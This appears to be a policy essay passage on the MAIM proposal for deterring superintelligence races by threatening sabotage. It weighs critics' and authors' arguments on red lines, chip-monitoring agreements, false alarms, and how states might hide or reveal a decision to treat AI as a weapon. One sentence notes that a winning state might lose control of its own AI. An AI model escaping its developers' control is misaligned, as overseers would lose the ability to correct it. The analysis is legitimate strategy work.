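*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that outsiders can't monitor the proposed red line. AI already helps with AI research and will do more of the work each year, so a developer could approach full automation gradually without taking a step that clearly justified an attack. By the time a rival was sure, it might have very little time left. MIRI also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that threats would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can't make a precise threat until it knows what inspections would reveal.

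Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to disrupt it. They add that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't defined "sufficiently", but no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a grid failure would be obvious to everyone, while a rival might not notice that a laboratory had automated its research.

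They reply to the circularity objection that states would begin with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. This is plausible, since intelligence agencies will spy on AI laboratories anyway. But the crucial evidence would then come from people and computers inside the laboratories. Satellite images could show an attacker where to strike but would be little help in deciding when to do so.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare mutual sabotage with nuclear deterrence. AI progress is ambiguous and hard to see coming, unlike a missile launch. Developers might also hide their sites or spread the work across many of them. If sabotage destroyed one data center, the owner could move the work to another.

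Some experience supports their last point. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence that the MIRI author had seen, covert sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise doubts that anyone could credibly threaten hundreds of targets.

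Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be useful without stopping a determined state. It might push the state toward less risky methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. This claim is weaker than the one in the original paper, and more believable. But *Against racing to AGI* points out that protection has its own danger, because rivals could threaten AI projects only with missiles if the projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage.

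Another doubt is whether leaders would attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes better, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

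They also object that their critics blame deterrence for dangers that come from the race, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. They are right, but that doesn't solve the problem. If the danger comes from states that can't see what their rivals are doing, the safety of a sabotage policy depends on how good the intelligence behind it is.

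### A rule that would make hardware diagnostic

MIRI prefers an earlier red line that outsiders could monitor, such as a limit on making advanced chips or gathering them in one place. Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted such an international agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place to keep them in a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips to check how they were being used.

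Today an unmonitored cluster of 10,000 chips means very little, because ordinary companies have such clusters. If such an agreement led every law-abiding company to move its chips into monitored buildings, an unmonitored cluster would be good evidence of cheating, but it would still not show whether AI was a superweapon.

DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as much computation as the proposed agreement would allow. If AI is a general-purpose technology, countries would give up many of its benefits to prevent a decisive weapon that would not have emerged anyway. The agreement would also be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s use roughly as much power as a few homes with the heating on, so satellites could not find them, and the proposal relies heavily on chip records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

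### False alarms and misses

AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling good chips, concludes that China is pulling ahead and orders sabotage, but China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Such a mistake is plausible, because the H200 chips piled up in Hong Kong could have looked like a strategic reserve to an analyst who didn't know that Beijing was keeping them out.

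An attack on data centers would immediately deprive hospitals, banks and businesses of computers they depend on. The response would do more harm. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even sabotage without explosives could start a nuclear crisis. An attack prompted by a false alarm would also make later judgments harder, because the victim would hide and harden its data centers to defend them, and its rivals would then see the features they associate with a superweapon.

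Missing a superweapon project is possible only if the superweapon camp is right, but it could be worse than a false alarm. One state would gain permanent power over the others, and no later government could correct the mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the winner might lose control of its own AI, which gives even its allies a reason to fear the project.

People who believe a miss would be catastrophic will accept many false alarms, but the case for an attack also depends on what it would achieve. If it had only a 50% chance of preventing the rival's success, it would avert half the expected loss, and the confidence needed to justify it would roughly double. If it only delayed the rival by a few months, it might avert almost none of it. States that are not behind also pose a danger. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash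 ask whether a state might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for itself.

### Signs that come too late

Seizure, secrecy and hardening are informative because a government would rarely choose them unless it thought AI was decisive. For the same reason, they appear only after the government has reached that conclusion. A government could take over a finished data center far faster than anyone could build one. Anthropic switched its models off on the day the Commerce Department sent its letter, after a process so short that other agencies had not reviewed it. Foreign governments would have had no time to prepare.

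The features visible in December 2026 mostly fit a general-purpose technology. Cloud companies rent chips to their competitors, the US government licenses some chip sales to China, and Chinese laboratories give their models away. This is fairly good evidence that neither government has organized its computing power around a decisive weapon. It is much weaker evidence that AI won't become one, because a government that hasn't decided yet would behave the same way in either case.

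A government that *had* decided could also hide its decision cheaply. If it set aside a tenth of a one-gigawatt site for a secret program, it would lose about $200 million a month in revenue, which any large state could afford, and the rest of the site would keep serving customers. It could keep publishing models that were a year behind its best. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might deliberately make its progress hard to judge, as part of a strategy of resisting threats. A weak state might instead put guards and concrete around an ordinary data center to seem more advanced than it is.

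Actions that can't be reversed are harder to fake. A state can cancel a lease or change a policy, but it can't recall chips that a rival has already installed or weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A government that gave away its best chips and models would show real confidence that a lead didn't matter. But outsiders couldn't confirm that these were its best without knowing what it had kept, and for models that depends on tests inside the laboratory.
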